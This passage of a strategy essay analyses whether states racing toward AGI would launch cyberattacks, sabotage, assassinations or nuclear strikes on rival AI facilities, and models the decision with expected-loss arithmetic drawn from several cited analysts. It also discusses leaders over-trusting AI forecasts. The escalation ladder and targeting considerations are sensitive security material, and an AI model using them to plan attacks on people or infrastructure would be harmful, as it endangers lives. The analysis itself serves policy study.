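None of the actions Delaney lists under MAIM is a disarming strike. In rising order of severity, they are:

- cyberattacks on data centres and training runs;
- sabotage that nobody can trace;
- assassinations of leading researchers;
- conventional missile strikes;
- small nuclear strikes on AI facilities;
- nuclear explosions high above the country that would wreck electronics over a wide area.

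He thinks each is much less likely than the milder ones. He puts the chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months, if it expected disempowerment, at about 60 per cent, and the chance that the United States would then back down also at 60 per cent. Multiplying these by his 70 per cent for the first step gives about a 25 per cent chance that such threats or attacks would slow the race. A disarming strike would be far more extreme than most of the actions in that estimate, so its probability must be much lower.

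All these actions leave the victim's nuclear forces intact, so a leader can try the milder ones first and stop if the victim threatens to escalate. A leader who launches a disarming strike gives up that option. The strike becomes attractive only if the leader thinks milder attacks would fail or would bring nuclear retaliation anyway.

A country that is behind can also copy the leader's technology. Mueller suggests that China might let the United States reach AGI first, then steal or reproduce the technology and try to put it to better use. CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China gets there first, but it also recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene to stop China. Copying works less well if the leading country has far more computer chips, because a stolen model still needs hardware to run on.

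A disarming strike might not end the rival's AI programme. Data centres are separate targets from missile silos and submarine bases, so the attacker would also have to destroy them or use threats to make the disarmed rival stop its research. Mazarr writes that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Delaney counters that computing power is still concentrated and fairly easy to sabotage. Both can be right, because destroying a few huge data centres might delay a programme by months or years without ending it. The engineers would still know how to build the system, and copies of the models could survive elsewhere.

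A delay may still be worth something, but only if the attacker uses the time well. Suppose a successful strike sets the rival back two years but leaves the attacker with a loss of 5 per cent of D. If the attacker is still behind after the two years, it has suffered that loss and made a lasting enemy, and it must decide whether to attack again.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States build an AI industry that can survive attack and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons as they appear. The first measure lowers an attacker's B in the decision rule, because a strike would achieve less. The second lowers America's own B, because the United States would have less to fear from losing the AI race. Both measures make war less attractive without requiring the two countries to trust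 each other.

One possible drawback of hardening data centres is that it can remove a less drastic alternative to war. In the earlier example, sabotage cut the chance of domination to 12.5 per cent and a strike cut it to 10. If stronger security made sabotage useless but left the strike just as effective, B would return to 20 per cent of D. If dispersal also weakened the strike, so that it cut the chance only from 30 per cent to 25, B would be no larger than C and attacking would not be worthwhile. Protecting the programme against sabotage therefore discourages a disarming strike only if the programme could also survive the strike. Delaney notes the opposite policy for people who think sabotage could keep the race safe, which is to leave data centres remote and somewhat vulnerable so that a rival can disable them without killing many people.

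### Attacking from ahead and from behind

The country ahead in AI and the country behind both have reasons to consider attacking, but the one with more to fear is usually less likely to succeed.

For the country that is behind, B can be very large, since it might lose its independence. But p is small, because its opponent would have better sensors, better defences and probably a better idea of what was coming. If p were 10 per cent and C were 5 per cent of D, B would have to exceed 95 per cent of D. China's position today is even worse, because it has too few warheads to destroy the American silos and no known way to find the submarines. A disarming strike would make sense for China only if domination seemed nearly certain and at least as bad as full American retaliation. No public evidence suggests that its leaders think so. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts mostly see a gradual competition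 in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

A closing window does not by itself make attacking worthwhile for the weaker side, though people often say it would push that side to attack. Suppose its chance of escaping retaliation is 40 per cent today and will be 10 per cent in three years. Attacking today has an expected loss of 65 per cent of D. If B is 30 per cent of D, attacking is not worthwhile today, even though it will be a worse option later. A closing window matters to a leader who already finds attacking worthwhile but would otherwise wait for better information. It can also raise B indirectly, if the defences that are closing the window would let the rival threaten the country without fear of retaliation.

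The country ahead in AI has the better chance of a successful strike. If p were 90 per cent, B would have to exceed only 15 per cent of D. But the leader also has less to prevent, because a rival that merely caught up would restore something like the present balance, which both countries have lived with for decades. B is large only if the leader believes that the rival would overtake it or lose control of its AI, or that a monopoly would bring gains worth a nuclear war. The leader would also have safer ways to use its lead, such as strengthening its own defences or staying ahead. Delaney argues that even with a decisive advantage, the United States might lose more than it gained by disempowering China, because of the lost trade and the remaining risk to American cities.

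Burdette and Demelash conclude that war over AGI is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to start a war to preserve its own monopoly than to prevent a rival's. A later version of their paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion. The decision rule may explain this finding, since a monopolist's larger p can outweigh its smaller B. But the finding is based on three scenarios, and the nearest historical case is evidence against it, since the United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years and did not attack to keep it.

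The leading country's best opportunity could be brief. Its p might rise as its sensors and interceptors improve, then fall as the rival's AI produces better decoys and quieter submarines. A leader who believed that p had peaked would have to decide on an attack before learning whether the rival was dangerous. Goldstein and Salib's warning that a country might attack before its rivals obtain AGI fits this situation best.

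In a crisis, each country could also come to fear that the other was about to strike, as Schelling described. In Kreps et al., the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage warns that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it thought a rival was close to neutralising its deterrent. Fearon considers this kind of fear more dangerous than a calm decision to attack. In the decision rule, the fear raises B by adding the chance that the other side is about to strike.

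### A confident estimate that is wrong

A leader would act on an estimate of p, but the outcome would depend on its true value, which nobody would know beforehand. Suppose an AI system estimates a 95 per cent chance of escaping retaliation when the true chance is 70 per cent. A leader willing to accept a 15 per cent chance of retaliation would attack, expecting to lose 10 per cent of D to avoid losing 20 per cent. The true expected loss from attacking would be 35 per cent of D.

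Better AI could make this mistake more likely. People come to trust a system that has been right about thousands of weather forecasts or software faults. The system could check those answers and learn from them, but nobody can rehearse a disarming strike. Fearon argues that AGI might improve the simulations, but people would find it very hard to tell whether the new forecasts were better or "highly misleading".

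A sensible leader would allow for the system being wrong. Suppose it estimates a 97 per cent chance of escaping retaliation, but the leader thinks the chance would be only 50 per cent if the system had modelled the problem wrongly. If he will accept a 15 per cent chance of retaliation, he could attack even if he believed there was a one in four chance of such an error. If he will accept only 5 per cent, he would have to put the chance of error below about 4 per cent. The less risk of retaliation a leader will accept, the more his decision depends on his trust in the system rather than on its estimate.

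Choosing the best-looking of many plans can also inflate the estimated chance of escaping retaliation. If ten plans each have a true 80 per cent chance, and a system's estimates are typically off by five percentage points in either direction, the best-looking plan will on average appear to have about an 88 per cent chance. With a thousand such plans, the best-looking one will appear to have about a 96 per cent chance. A leader willing to accept a 15 per cent risk of retaliation would reject the average plan but accept the best-looking one, even though its true chance is also 80 per cent. This calculation assumes that the errors are independent. If all the plans share one mistake, comparing them will not reveal it.

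Estimates of B can be wrong in the same way, and the two errors can reinforce each other. Mazarr doubts that intelligence about a rival's AI progress could ever be reliable enough to justify a war, partly because no obvious threshold marks the point of danger. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of RAND exercises about the arrival of AGI. Participants who believed in a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. Those procedures give sceptics a chance to question an estimate, so a leader who sees higher stakes may check the odds less carefully.

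AI could sometimes make leaders less confident. If each side suspects that the other has hacked its computers, neither can be sure that its weapons will work or that its data are real. Fearon thinks this uncertainty could make peace slightly more likely when both sides are about equally good at hacking. A country with a large lead might not have these doubts, even though they could be warranted.

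A leader could test part of an estimate before relying on it. The navy could hide its own submarines and see whether the system found them, or analysts could check whether it correctly predicted where a rival's missile trucks would be the next morning. Repeated success would be evidence that the system can find targets, but little evidence of whether the rival's leaders would launch on warning.
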